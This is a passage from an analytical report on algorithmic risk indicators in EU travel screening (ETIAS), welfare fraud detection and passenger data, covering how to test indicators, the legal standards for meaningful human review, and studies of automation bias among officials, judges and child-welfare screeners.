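The indicators described so far could be short rules that an official can read, but that may change. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA, the agency responsible for the EU's large databases, has announced that ETIAS may use AI. How it would do so is uncertain, and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula has warned that "all options are open". According to Statewatch, eu-LISA has even envisaged in a report that AI tools could handle an entire decision to classify someone as a risk. It is difficult to see how that could be lawful, since the Regulation requires people to review hits.

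An AI tool that only proposes patterns for the Central Unit to test would be less of a problem. Statewatch reads the passenger-data judgment as ruling out even this kind of tool. The Unit could use the tool's proposals under the narrower reading of the ban on self-learning criteria, if people test and approve them.

The EU's AI Act may not apply to ETIAS until years after its launch. According to Statewatch, the Act exempts any EU information system in operation before 2 August 2027 until at least the end of 2030. If ETIAS starts in spring 2027, it may have more than three years before the Act's requirements apply to it. If it starts that autumn, it would seem to miss the exemption. In either case, Article 33 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply from the first day.

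Until the summer of 2026, the official plan was to start the EU travel authorisation scheme in the last quarter of the year. eu-LISA's management board discussed the start on 17 June, as a spokesperson confirmed in a report cited by VisasNews. The official website then dropped the date, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reports that the Commission told Which? only that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place". In mid-October, Corry described the scheme as on hold indefinitely and unlikely to start before 2027, mainly because the EU wants the EES to be completely stable first.

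The delay gives the Central Unit more data for testing its indicators before they affect anyone, because each month that the EES works properly adds arrivals and departures. The Unit can use these records to learn about nationality and age. But the EES doesn't record visitors' education or occupation, so the Unit probably can't learn about construction workers until people start filling in ETIAS forms.

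### A trial on real cases

An indicator that did well on fresh records may still behave differently in use. Live applications contain typing errors and missing answers, and the people who apply may not resemble those in the archive. A trial is meant to catch such differences before they do much harm.

The mildest form of test is a silent trial. The software records which applicants the indicator would have flagged but doesn't show the flags to anyone, and the organisation later checks what those applicants did. This works well for overstaying. If the Central Unit lets 400 construction workers travel as usual and the EES records when they leave, the unit can learn how often the indicator would have been right without stopping anyone from travelling because of it. A silent trial can't work for drug smuggling, because nobody learns what was in an unopened suitcase. It also can't show what reviewers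 will do with the flags, which requires a live pilot.

Amsterdam ran a pilot of Smart Check, a model meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city trained the model on historical data, and the model used 15 data points. When it flagged an application for investigation, a city employee checked the result. At the end of the pilot, the city would decide whether this way of working was better for residents.

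Few public bodies have prepared an indicator as carefully as Amsterdam did. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that the city allowed to follow the project, recounts that the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, consulted academics, audited the model extensively for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical blog post, identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see how much each one added to a person's score.

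When early tests showed bias, the city revised the model. In the register, it presented equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach, citing its own analysis of characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The city gave up the system after a pilot on live applications showed that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

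The direction of the bias seems to have changed. The Digital Speaker blog post says that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women, which would make the bias against women new. But the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the project says that some biases, including against women, "remained" in the pilot, which suggests that they had been there all along.

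A reversal of this kind is quite possible. One of the city's corrections was to reweight the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Weights that suit the old cases may overcorrect for new applicants, making the model err in the other direction. Chance may also contribute. Suppose a pilot includes 200 men and 200 women whose applications are all in order, and the model wrongly flags 20 of the men and 28 of the women. Even if the model's long-run error rate is the same for both sexes, a gap at least that large will appear in more than one pilot in five. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the city would need about 1,000 men and 1,000 women with correct applications.

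The result also depends on how officials measure fairness. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 200 of the men's applications and 100 of the women's contain serious errors. A model flags half of the applications with serious errors in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct, so it treats men and women equally on both measures. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 800 men with correct applications (12.5%) and only 50 of the 900 women (5.6%). If the city changes the model to make those two percentages equal, it can no longer keep both of the other measures equal. If officials don't choose a measure before the pilot, they can choose one afterwards that supports the decision they wanted.

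People still disagree about what Smart Check proves. The article quotes a critic who saw unfixable problems in it, while De Koning, who managed the pilot, was proud of the work. The Digital Speaker concludes that the project "proved algorithms can discriminate faster", but nothing in the account concerns speed. One failed model can't show that every such model must fail, but it is strong evidence against the idea that good intentions, audits and an explainable design are enough, because Amsterdam had all of these and the model still did badly on live applications.

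De Koning has some reason for pride, because the city found the fault in the pilot and stopped, which is what a trial is for. It is still unclear whether letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate is any fairer. They may wrongly suspect some groups too, and the city can only know by measuring their choices in the same way.

Asking the people affected was also sensible, even though it didn't save the project. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, people who don't receive benefits systematically overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when they could earn a reward for accuracy. A committee of officials alone would probably make the same mistake.

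### Whether an indicator beats chance

Suppose a customs service searches 1,000 travellers flagged by an indicator and finds drugs on ten of them. The service cannot tell whether this is a good result without knowing how many finds it would make among travellers chosen at random. If it would also find drugs on ten in every 1,000 of those, the indicator is worthless.

To find out whether the indicator beats chance, the service needs to compare it with a group of travellers chosen at random. Comparing it with travellers whom officers pick by instinct isn't enough, because their instinct may be worse than chance. If the service searches 1,000 random travellers and finds nothing, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of travellers carry drugs. The indicator's 1% hit rate then looks at least three times as good as chance. A random group of 100 would be too small, because finding nothing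 in 100 searches is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and at that rate the indicator would be worse than chance.

The officers should not know who is in which group. If they know that the computer has flagged someone, they may search more thoroughly and find more, which would make the indicator look more accurate than it is. The random searches also produce records that don't depend on whom officers already distrusted, and analysts can look for new patterns in those records.

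Even this method fails for very rare offences. In the earlier airport example, the rule about late cash purchases was right once in 10,000 flags. A trial with 1,000 flagged travellers would find no couriers nine times out of ten, and a trial of a useless rule would usually find none either. No affordable experiment could distinguish the two rules. An authority that still wants to use such an indicator should admit that it is relying on its theory of how couriers behave, and should keep the consequences of a flag very mild.

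Random searches burden people who have given no reason for suspicion. If each search takes 15 minutes, 1,000 searches take up 250 hours of travellers' time, and nearly all of these travellers are innocent. The service learns something from the searches, but most of the benefit goes to others. However, being selected at random implies no accusation, and the burden doesn't fall on the same group every time. Random searches also protect people who would otherwise face years of searches because of an indicator that never worked. These benefits seem enough to justify a bag search. A home visit to a welfare recipient chosen at random is much harder to justify, so a welfare office should compare groups using lighter checks, such as a request for one document.

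An indicator for overstaying is hard to test once it is live, because national units will refuse some of the people it flags, and a person who never travelled can't overstay. If reviewers are good at their work, the flagged people they let in will go home on time, so even a good indicator will begin to look useless. The Central Unit could learn more by letting a random few of the flagged applicants travel as if they had not been flagged, and those applicants would benefit from the experiment. This would probably require a change in the law, because the Regulation requires people to process every hit, and it would be reckless where the flag concerns terrorism.

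### Expiry and withdrawal

An indicator that is accurate when an official approves it can be wrong a year later. The construction workers' city may recover from a recession, or the workers may start travelling elsewhere. Article 33 requires the Commission to review the specific risks at least every six months, but it sets no date on which an indicator lapses.

An indicator with an expiry date stops being used unless officials renew it, whereas one that is only due for review stays in use if busy officials postpone the review. An expiry date therefore removes indicators that officials no longer believe in but have not deleted.

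But six months may be too short for a good test. If 200 construction workers arrive in that time, on average two will overstay if the indicator is worthless and six if it is good. If the Unit renews the indicator when at least four overstay, it will renew a worthless one about one time in seven and let a good one lapse about as often. The Unit could set a longer period for indicators that flag few people, or combine several periods before deciding. It should combine periods only if it says so at the start, since otherwise it can keep adding months until the figures look right.

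It should also be possible to withdraw an indicator between reviews, for example when wrong flags suddenly multiply. Under the ETIAS rules, the Central Unit must consult the Screening Board before it creates or deletes an indicator. With two meetings a year, a harmful indicator could stay in use for months unless the Board also gives advice between meetings. It would be safer to let the Unit suspend an indicator at once and consult the Board afterwards. The flags and refusals that a deleted indicator caused should also be removed from the statistics, where they could help to bring it back.

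In the United States, Customs and Border Protection compares travellers with targeting rules, and the Transportation Security Administration used rules to choose passengers for extra screening or, in a programme called Quiet Skies, for observation by air marshals. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security. According to the department's privacy documents, its privacy office, civil-rights office and lawyers reviewed the rules every quarter. They checked whether each rule still reflected current intelligence, whether it affected ordinary travellers more than necessary, and whether the agency had switched off rules it no longer needed.

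It is unclear how much of this remained after 2025. In March, the department announced cuts that removed nearly all the civil-rights office's staff. After advocacy groups sued, the department said the office would continue to perform the duties required by law. In June it ended Quiet Skies, but the border agency's targeting rules continued. The privacy office and the lawyers could go on reviewing those rules without the civil-rights office, and outsiders would see the change only if the department published who had taken part.

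## What a reviewer of a flagged case must do

Suppose the rule about late cash purchases has passed its tests, an official has signed off on it, and it has flagged the woman flying to the funeral. An officer at the Passenger Information Unit then reviews her file. EU law describes this task in unusual detail because the Court of Justice had to decide what would make passenger screening acceptable. For welfare offices and banks, the law mostly settles whether a person must be involved and leaves open how good the review must be.

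### The standard for air passengers

In paragraphs 202 to 209 of the 2022 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the unit to review individual matches "by non-automated means", so a second program can't do the checking. The officer must look for false positives and discriminatory results, even though the unit should already have kept discrimination out of the criteria.

Under paragraph 204, the unit may pass on a match only if, after the review, it has something capable of giving rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The officer therefore doesn't have to find out about the funeral or otherwise prove that the traveller is harmless. If nothing in the file supports a suspicion, the officer must drop the flag. An office reverses this requirement if it makes staff justify every flag they drop but lets them forward the others with a click.

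The Court didn't put a number on reasonable suspicion, but a flag alone hardly seems enough when, as in the earlier example, only 0.9% of flagged travellers pose the risk. Under paragraph 206, the officer must verify "whether and to what extent" the match concerns someone who may really be involved. A unit might argue that anyone who meets its criteria is a reasonable suspect by definition, because the criteria must already target people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect. On that reading, the officer would only have to check that the booking data were correct, which is less than paragraph 206 requires.

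Paragraph 204 also forbids the unit from passing on a match when it has reason to believe that the automated processing leads to discriminatory results. Read literally, this applies even if the officer has found good grounds for suspicion in the file. A unit that found a probable courier this way would be very reluctant to let him go, and the Court didn't discuss the conflict.

An officer is also unlikely to notice discrimination from a few files, so the unit has to combine all the officers' results and show them the totals.

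The Court also wanted different officers to treat similar cases alike. Member states must lay down clear and precise rules to guide the review, and each unit must set objective review criteria. It must also document the reviews, so that it can monitor itself and others can check whether it acted lawfully.

After the unit forwards a case, the police may not make a decision that significantly affects the passenger only because of the automated processing. They must consider the officer's result and, where applicable, prefer it to the computer's. This preference matters mainly when an officer forwards a case with reservations, for example that the payment looks odd but the travel history is reassuring, since flags the officer drops shouldn't reach the police. The police can't then rely on the computer's match and ignore the officer's reservations.

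The next two paragraphs of the judgment give the officer another reason to keep good notes. The authorities needn't show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but she must be able to understand how the screening and review criteria work so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. An authority would find it hard to defend a case if the file contained only "match confirmed".

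### When a signature counts as no review

The passenger standard covers only airline bookings. Welfare offices and banks work mainly under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for the police.

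Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018, an office can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposes. If someone routinely applies the computer's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as "solely" automated. The guidelines require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

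Nominal review is therefore legally the same as no review, and a decision that depends on it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Proving that a review was nominal is difficult because a clerk's signature looks the same whether or not the clerk read the file.

Many flags may also fall outside Article 22 because they only start an inquiry. If a flag sends a claimant's file to an investigator, the welfare office can argue that it hasn't yet made a decision with a significant effect. That argument is plausible if the investigator asks for one payslip, but much less so if the office suspends payments during the inquiry.

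In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to banks. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA denied making the decision and the bank hadn't calculated the score.

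The same reasoning could apply to a central fraud office that scores claimants for local welfare offices. If the local offices stop payments to nearly everyone with a high score, the central office has probably made the decisions in the legal sense. Its legal position therefore depends on how carefully local staff review cases, which it may know very little about.

To test whether a reviewer "draws strongly" on the score, an organisation can find out by experiment whether they would have reached the same result from the same file if the score had been different. This is a better test than how often reviewers agree with the score, because if 95 in every 100 flags are right, good reviewers will confirm about 95 of them.

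### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

As of early December 2026, the EU rule on exclusively automated decisions has not changed. The European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on such decisions. EDRi (2026) likewise complained that the rule would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

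The member states moved closer to the critics. The April compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions, and added a clarification about contracts. Under the June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a bank could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to refuse loans by computer, but it would do little for welfare offices, because a benefit claim normally involves no contract.

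The governments agreed on their position on 21 October. Negotiations will start only once the European Parliament also has a position, which it expects in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

### What newer laws and guidance add

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

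These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported a deal on a new timeline in May, and according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) the postponed deadlines have been in force since July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including policing, migration, public benefits and credit scoring. Until then, a welfare office with a new risk model must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not Article 14 of the AI Act.

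The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a version of the token-gesture test into law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify as meaningful involvement.

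The same Act also relaxed the restriction, so organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other decisions, a human reviewer may therefore look at the case only afterwards, and only if someone asks. This can work for a refused loan, which the applicant knows about, but it offers little protection to someone who never learns that a pattern made an authority suspicious of her.

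Regulators have also given more practical advice. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention covers the reviewers, the technology, the work process and how the organisation supervises it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle data, discussed similar topics in TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025).

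The TechDispatch paper offers no legal interpretation, but its definition of meaningful oversight is stricter than the 2018 guidelines in one respect. It requires oversight to improve the quality of the decisions. A customs officer with full authority, good training and a complete file would satisfy the guidelines, but would not meet the paper's definition if they were still unable to tell couriers from tourists.

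The paper also warns organisations against using the reviewer as someone to blame. It cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, in which a human operator may instead protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame. A clerk who has two minutes for each file and signs every one is at high risk of being blamed in this way.

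### Six conditions for a real review

Taken together, the rules and guidance suggest six conditions. None of the three sets of rules in the table clearly demands them all.

| Condition | Air passengers (C-817/19) | GDPR guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to disagree | Human result takes preference | Required | Required |
| Evidence beyond the flag | Grounds for reasonable suspicion | All relevant data | Not stated |
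| Enough time | Not stated | Not stated | Only "necessary support" |
| Skill | Rules that guide and support staff | Competence | Competence and training |
| Knowing why the flag arose | Required in effect | Not stated for reviewers | Ability to interpret the output |
| Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Records of the review | Record of how far people are involved | Not stated |

The UK Act isn't in the table because the word "meaningful" could cover all six conditions or only some of them.

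Time gets the least attention, although the other conditions are of little use without it. An officer can't consider all the relevant data in 30 seconds. TechDispatch advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review", but no rule in the table sets a minimum.

A reviewer needs to know why a case was flagged, partly to avoid counting the same fact, such as the cash payment, twice. The people affected have a related right. In an Austrian case about a credit check (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that they can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation. An organisation that can explain a result to them should also be able to explain it to its own reviewer.

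The law supports the last condition least clearly. Many offices require a reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the computer's result, which makes agreement the quickest way to finish a file. If a written reason takes ten minutes, an officer with 40 flags would spend nearly seven hours writing to dismiss them all, but could confirm them all without writing anything. The remedy is to require reasons either way, and to require anyone who confirms a flag to name at least one supporting fact that the indicator didn't use. The duty to document passenger reviews comes close to this, since nobody can check whether a suspicion was reasonable without knowing what the officer based it on.

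### The reviewer as a second test

Meeting these conditions makes a good review possible, but doesn't show that the reviewer is any good. For that, it helps to treat the reviewer as a second test that each flag has to pass. The odds are the number of right flags divided by the number of wrong ones:

odds after review = odds before × (share of right flags confirmed / share of wrong flags confirmed)

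The passenger indicator produced 90 right flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. If the officers confirm 90% of the right flags and 5% of the wrong ones, the fraction in brackets is 18. They forward 81 right flags and 500 wrong ones, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 14%. If they confirm 95% of both, the fraction is 1 and precision stays at 0.9%, even though they have dismissed about 500 flags.

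The formula also shows what the six conditions are for. An officer without authority confirms every flag, so the fraction is 1. It is also 1 for an officer who sees only "matches trafficking profile", because right and wrong flags look identical. Time and skill can raise the fraction only if the file contains information that distinguishes couriers from other travellers.

The earlier table on consequences used invented thresholds of 5% for questions and a bag search and 50% for refusing a benefit. A precision of 14% would justify the bag search but is far too low to justify the refusal. To reach 50%, officers who confirm 81 of the correct flags could confirm no more than 81 of the 10,000 wrong ones, or 0.8%. An error rate that low is hard to achieve by reading files, so a serious consequence normally requires an investigation.

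### Half an hour or two minutes

At 30 minutes a flag, the officers need about 5,000 hours to review the 10,090 flags, roughly the work of three full-time officers. At two minutes a flag, they need about 340 hours, which one person could work in a little over two months.

The faster review saves money even if it is much less accurate. Suppose that in two minutes the officers still confirm 90% of the right flags but also confirm half of the wrong ones. They then forward 5,081 people instead of 581, and precision is only 1.6%. If customs officers spend 15 minutes searching each person, the searches take about 1,270 hours instead of 145. The authorities still spend only about 1,600 hours in all, compared with about 5,200 for the careful review, but 4,500 more innocent people have their bags searched. An authority that looks only at its own budget will therefore tend to choose the two-minute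 review.

As a compromise, officers could use the quick look only to dismiss flags, never to forward them. They would spend two minutes on every flag and half an hour on each of the 5,081 that remain, or about 2,900 hours in total. If on the longer look they confirm nine in ten of the remaining right flags and one in ten of the wrong ones, they forward 73 right flags and 500 wrong ones. Precision is about 13%, nearly as high as before, and the review takes a little over half the hours, but the unit misses eight more couriers.

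The workload may be more manageable in practice. Germany's 4,615 pattern cases in 2025 would take about 2,300 hours at half an hour each, which is work for one or two officers. The unit's 242,427 database cases would take about 8,100 hours even at two minutes each. But many of those raise simple questions of identity, so a unit could reasonably set aside more time for the pattern cases.

### Why an override rate proves little

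Organisations often judge human review by its override rate, the share of flags that reviewers dismiss. The table adds a third group of officers to the example. These officers confirm 6% of all flags at random.

| Officers | Override rate | Right flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (90% and 5%) | 94% | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Compliant (95% of both) | 5% | 86 | 9,500 | 0.9% |
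| Random (6% of both) | 94% | 5 | 600 | 0.9% |

The careful officers and those who override flags at random have the same override rate, but the random ones miss nearly all the real cases and improve nothing. So a high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are independent in any useful sense. They may be dismissing flags to clear the queue.

A low override rate is equally ambiguous. Suppose 95% of the flags from a bank's fraud indicator are correct. A perfect reviewer would override 5% of them, and so would a clerk who dismissed one flag in 20 without reading any.

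The confirmation rate becomes more informative once the organisation knows roughly what share of the flags were right before review. If only 90 of 10,090 flags are right and the officers confirm 95% of all flags, they must be confirming at least 94% of the wrong ones. The organisation can therefore tell that the review is failing without observing the officers. It can estimate the share of correct flags by thoroughly investigating a random sample, including some flags that the reviewers would have dismissed.

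### Planted flags and blind second reviews

A more direct method is to put cases with known answers into the queue. Airport security services test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. A passenger unit could mix fake bookings with real ones, record which fakes the officers confirm, and remove the fakes before anyone contacts the police.

The planted cases have to include correct flags as well as wrong ones, since an officer who dismissed everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The wrong ones should contain evidence against the flag that a careful reader would find, such as years of similar trips to visit family. Some could contain a plain mistake, such as a flag for paying cash when the passenger paid by card, because an officer who confirms such a flag probably hasn't opened the booking.

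Twenty planted wrong flags are enough to identify an officer who confirms nearly everything. Such an officer will confirm about 19 of them, while one whose true rate of confirming wrong flags is 5% will confirm five or more only about once in 400 tests. Measuring a good reviewer's rate takes many more cases. If an officer confirms five of 100 planted wrong flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. If the officer also confirms 90% of right flags, precision after review would be between 7% and 33%. With 400 planted cases and 20 confirmed, the range for precision narrows to about 10% to 21%.

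Realistic correct flags are harder to make. The unit can model them on couriers whom customs officers have caught, but those who weren't caught may look different. If the unit plants too many, officers will learn to expect more real cases than they normally see.

Blind second reviews use real cases instead of invented ones. Another officer reviews the same file without knowing what the first decided, and the unit compares the results. Agreement alone isn't very reassuring, because two officers who each confirm 95% of flags at random will agree about 90% of the time. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies files where the review criteria are unclear or one officer missed something.

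The unit can also use the second review as a safeguard by forwarding only the cases that both officers confirm. If each officer confirms 90% of right flags and 5% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent, precision rises from 14% to about 74%. Checking the 581 forwarded cases again would take about 290 hours. But the mistakes won't be independent, since an odd but innocent trip is likely to mislead both officers. If the second officer catches only half of the remaining wrong flags, precision rises to about 23%, which still justifies the extra hours. The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm some face matches and other remote biometric identifications, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities, but it doesn't require this for flags from patterns.

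The SCHUFA ruling calls for an experiment that measures how strongly people draw on the computer's result, and the unit can run it by hiding the flag in some files. Suppose the unit takes 400 real files and tells the officers about the flag in a random half of them. If they find grounds for suspicion in 60% of the files where they know about the flag and in 20% of the others, the 40-point difference comes from the flag and not from anything else in the files. Some influence is reasonable, since a flag from a precise indicator is evidence. But when only one flag in 112 is right, knowing about it should change an officer's conclusion very little.

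## How reviewers behave in experiments and at work

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment similar to the one with hidden flags, but varied whether people got advice from an AI and whether that advice discriminated. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose among applicants for jobs or loans. About a third decided without AI advice, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice.

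The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of a small investment to pay back to the person who lent it. The researchers trained the AIs on these results. In 2023 each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with six facts about each person, and picked one applicant from each pair. The professionals earned more if the applicants they picked had done more sums or repaid more.

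The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed the weight the AI gave to each fact, and the instructions warned that relying on the AI could lead to discrimination. Professionals who decided without AI tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

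Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. The advice's weak influence was still enough to reverse the group's gender bias, so reviewers can pass on an AI's discrimination even when they are sceptical of its advice.

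The experiment was a hard test for human review because the professionals had no facts about the applicants that the generic AI lacked. They could object to its values but had no extra information for correcting its predictions. An officer who can read a passenger's travel history is better placed to correct a prediction.

The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) sums this up as professionals often putting company interests above fairness. It's unclear from 13 volunteers how common this attitude is, but it may help explain why the warning did so little, since a warning about discrimination doesn't show staff that their employer wants them to act on it.

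### Too much trust and too little

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the computer raised no alarm. In an error of commission, someone acts on a false alarm despite evidence against it. An officer who forwards the file of the woman flying to the funeral despite her harmless travel history makes an error of commission. An officer who reviews only flagged files cannot correct errors of omission, because the couriers the indicator missed never reach the queue.

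Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from tasks whose answer someone could in principle check at the time, such as whether a cockpit warning is correct. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with an AI's help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

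Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where even the best predictor is often wrong and people lose faith in it after seeing it fail. A flag may concern a present fact, such as whether a passenger has drugs in her suitcase, or a forecast, such as whether a visitor will overstay. Officers looking for smugglers may therefore trust flags too much, and those assessing visitors may trust them too little, although this is only a guess based on other fields.

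In 2019, Green and Chen ran online experiments in which laypeople made predictions with the help of risk scores. According to Green's summary, algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but they struggle to tell good advice from bad and usually depart from it in the wrong cases. The participants also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. In a 2021 experiment, a risk score led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, without realising it. These results are older and come from people with no professional training, so studies of working officials are more informative.

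### Judges who overrule a risk score

The most detailed of those studies, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges could disagree for any reason, and did so in about 12% of the cases where the system recommended release and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

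The researchers wanted to measure skill and not leniency, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a court date or get arrested again. If the algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores, and only 12 of those would have caused trouble, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse. (These numbers are invented.)

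By this measure, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 90% did worse. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers had to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released, relying on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. The results held up when they made the estimate in several ways. But the findings depend on having such an estimate, because without one the data would be compatible with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%.

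So few of the travellers flagged by the passenger indicator are couriers that an officer who drops a flag at random is right about the traveller more than 99 times in 100. The study therefore gives officers no reason to stop dropping flags. But when officers choose a few hundred of the 10,000 flags to forward, they may do no better than chance.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes. The review concludes that such tools have at most a very modest impact.

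### Screeners who noticed a fault

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate, and since August 2016 software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Screeners need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the highest-risk calls. The county later discovered that the software had been misreading some of its inputs, often recording a zero instead of a count of past events, so screeners had seen some wrong scores.

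De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 calls from before the end of 2017. When the screen displayed a score so high that screeners needed approval not to investigate, they investigated 66% of cases. When the displayed score was that high only by mistake, they investigated 57%. Screeners were more likely to overrule the software when it was wrong, even though they had no way of knowing it was faulty.

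Reviewers were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Of the calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings support these choices. Among the calls they followed up, investigators judged that more than half of the families needed services when the score was too low, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range.

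The weaker result is the relevant one for flags, because a wrong flag is like a score that is too high. The screeners still investigated more than half of the calls that the fault had pushed into the top group. If between a tenth and a half of the calls in that group didn't belong there, the fraction in the earlier formula would be only about 1.2 to 1.3, compared with 18 for the careful passenger officers in the invented example.

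This comparison probably understates the screeners' skill, because a child who should have scored 16 instead of 18 may still need a visit. The errors were also usually small. The study examined an unplanned fault after the fact, so it can't isolate what made the screeners notice.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, revised February 2026) reports a newer field trial that measured what happened to children. It took place at a US child protection agency where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in that group than in the rest, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

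The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm, but not more of those with high scores, so they weren't simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that seeing the score led the teams to consider facts it didn't include, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The gains came mainly from the more complex cases.

The trial is strong evidence that an algorithm can help people, because it randomly assigned which families' teams could see the score, but weaker evidence that people improve on an algorithm, because both groups had human teams. The agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have done and found that the teams with the score would probably have been more accurate and fairer than the algorithm alone. The narrowing of racial and income gaps in harm was not statistically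 significant.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

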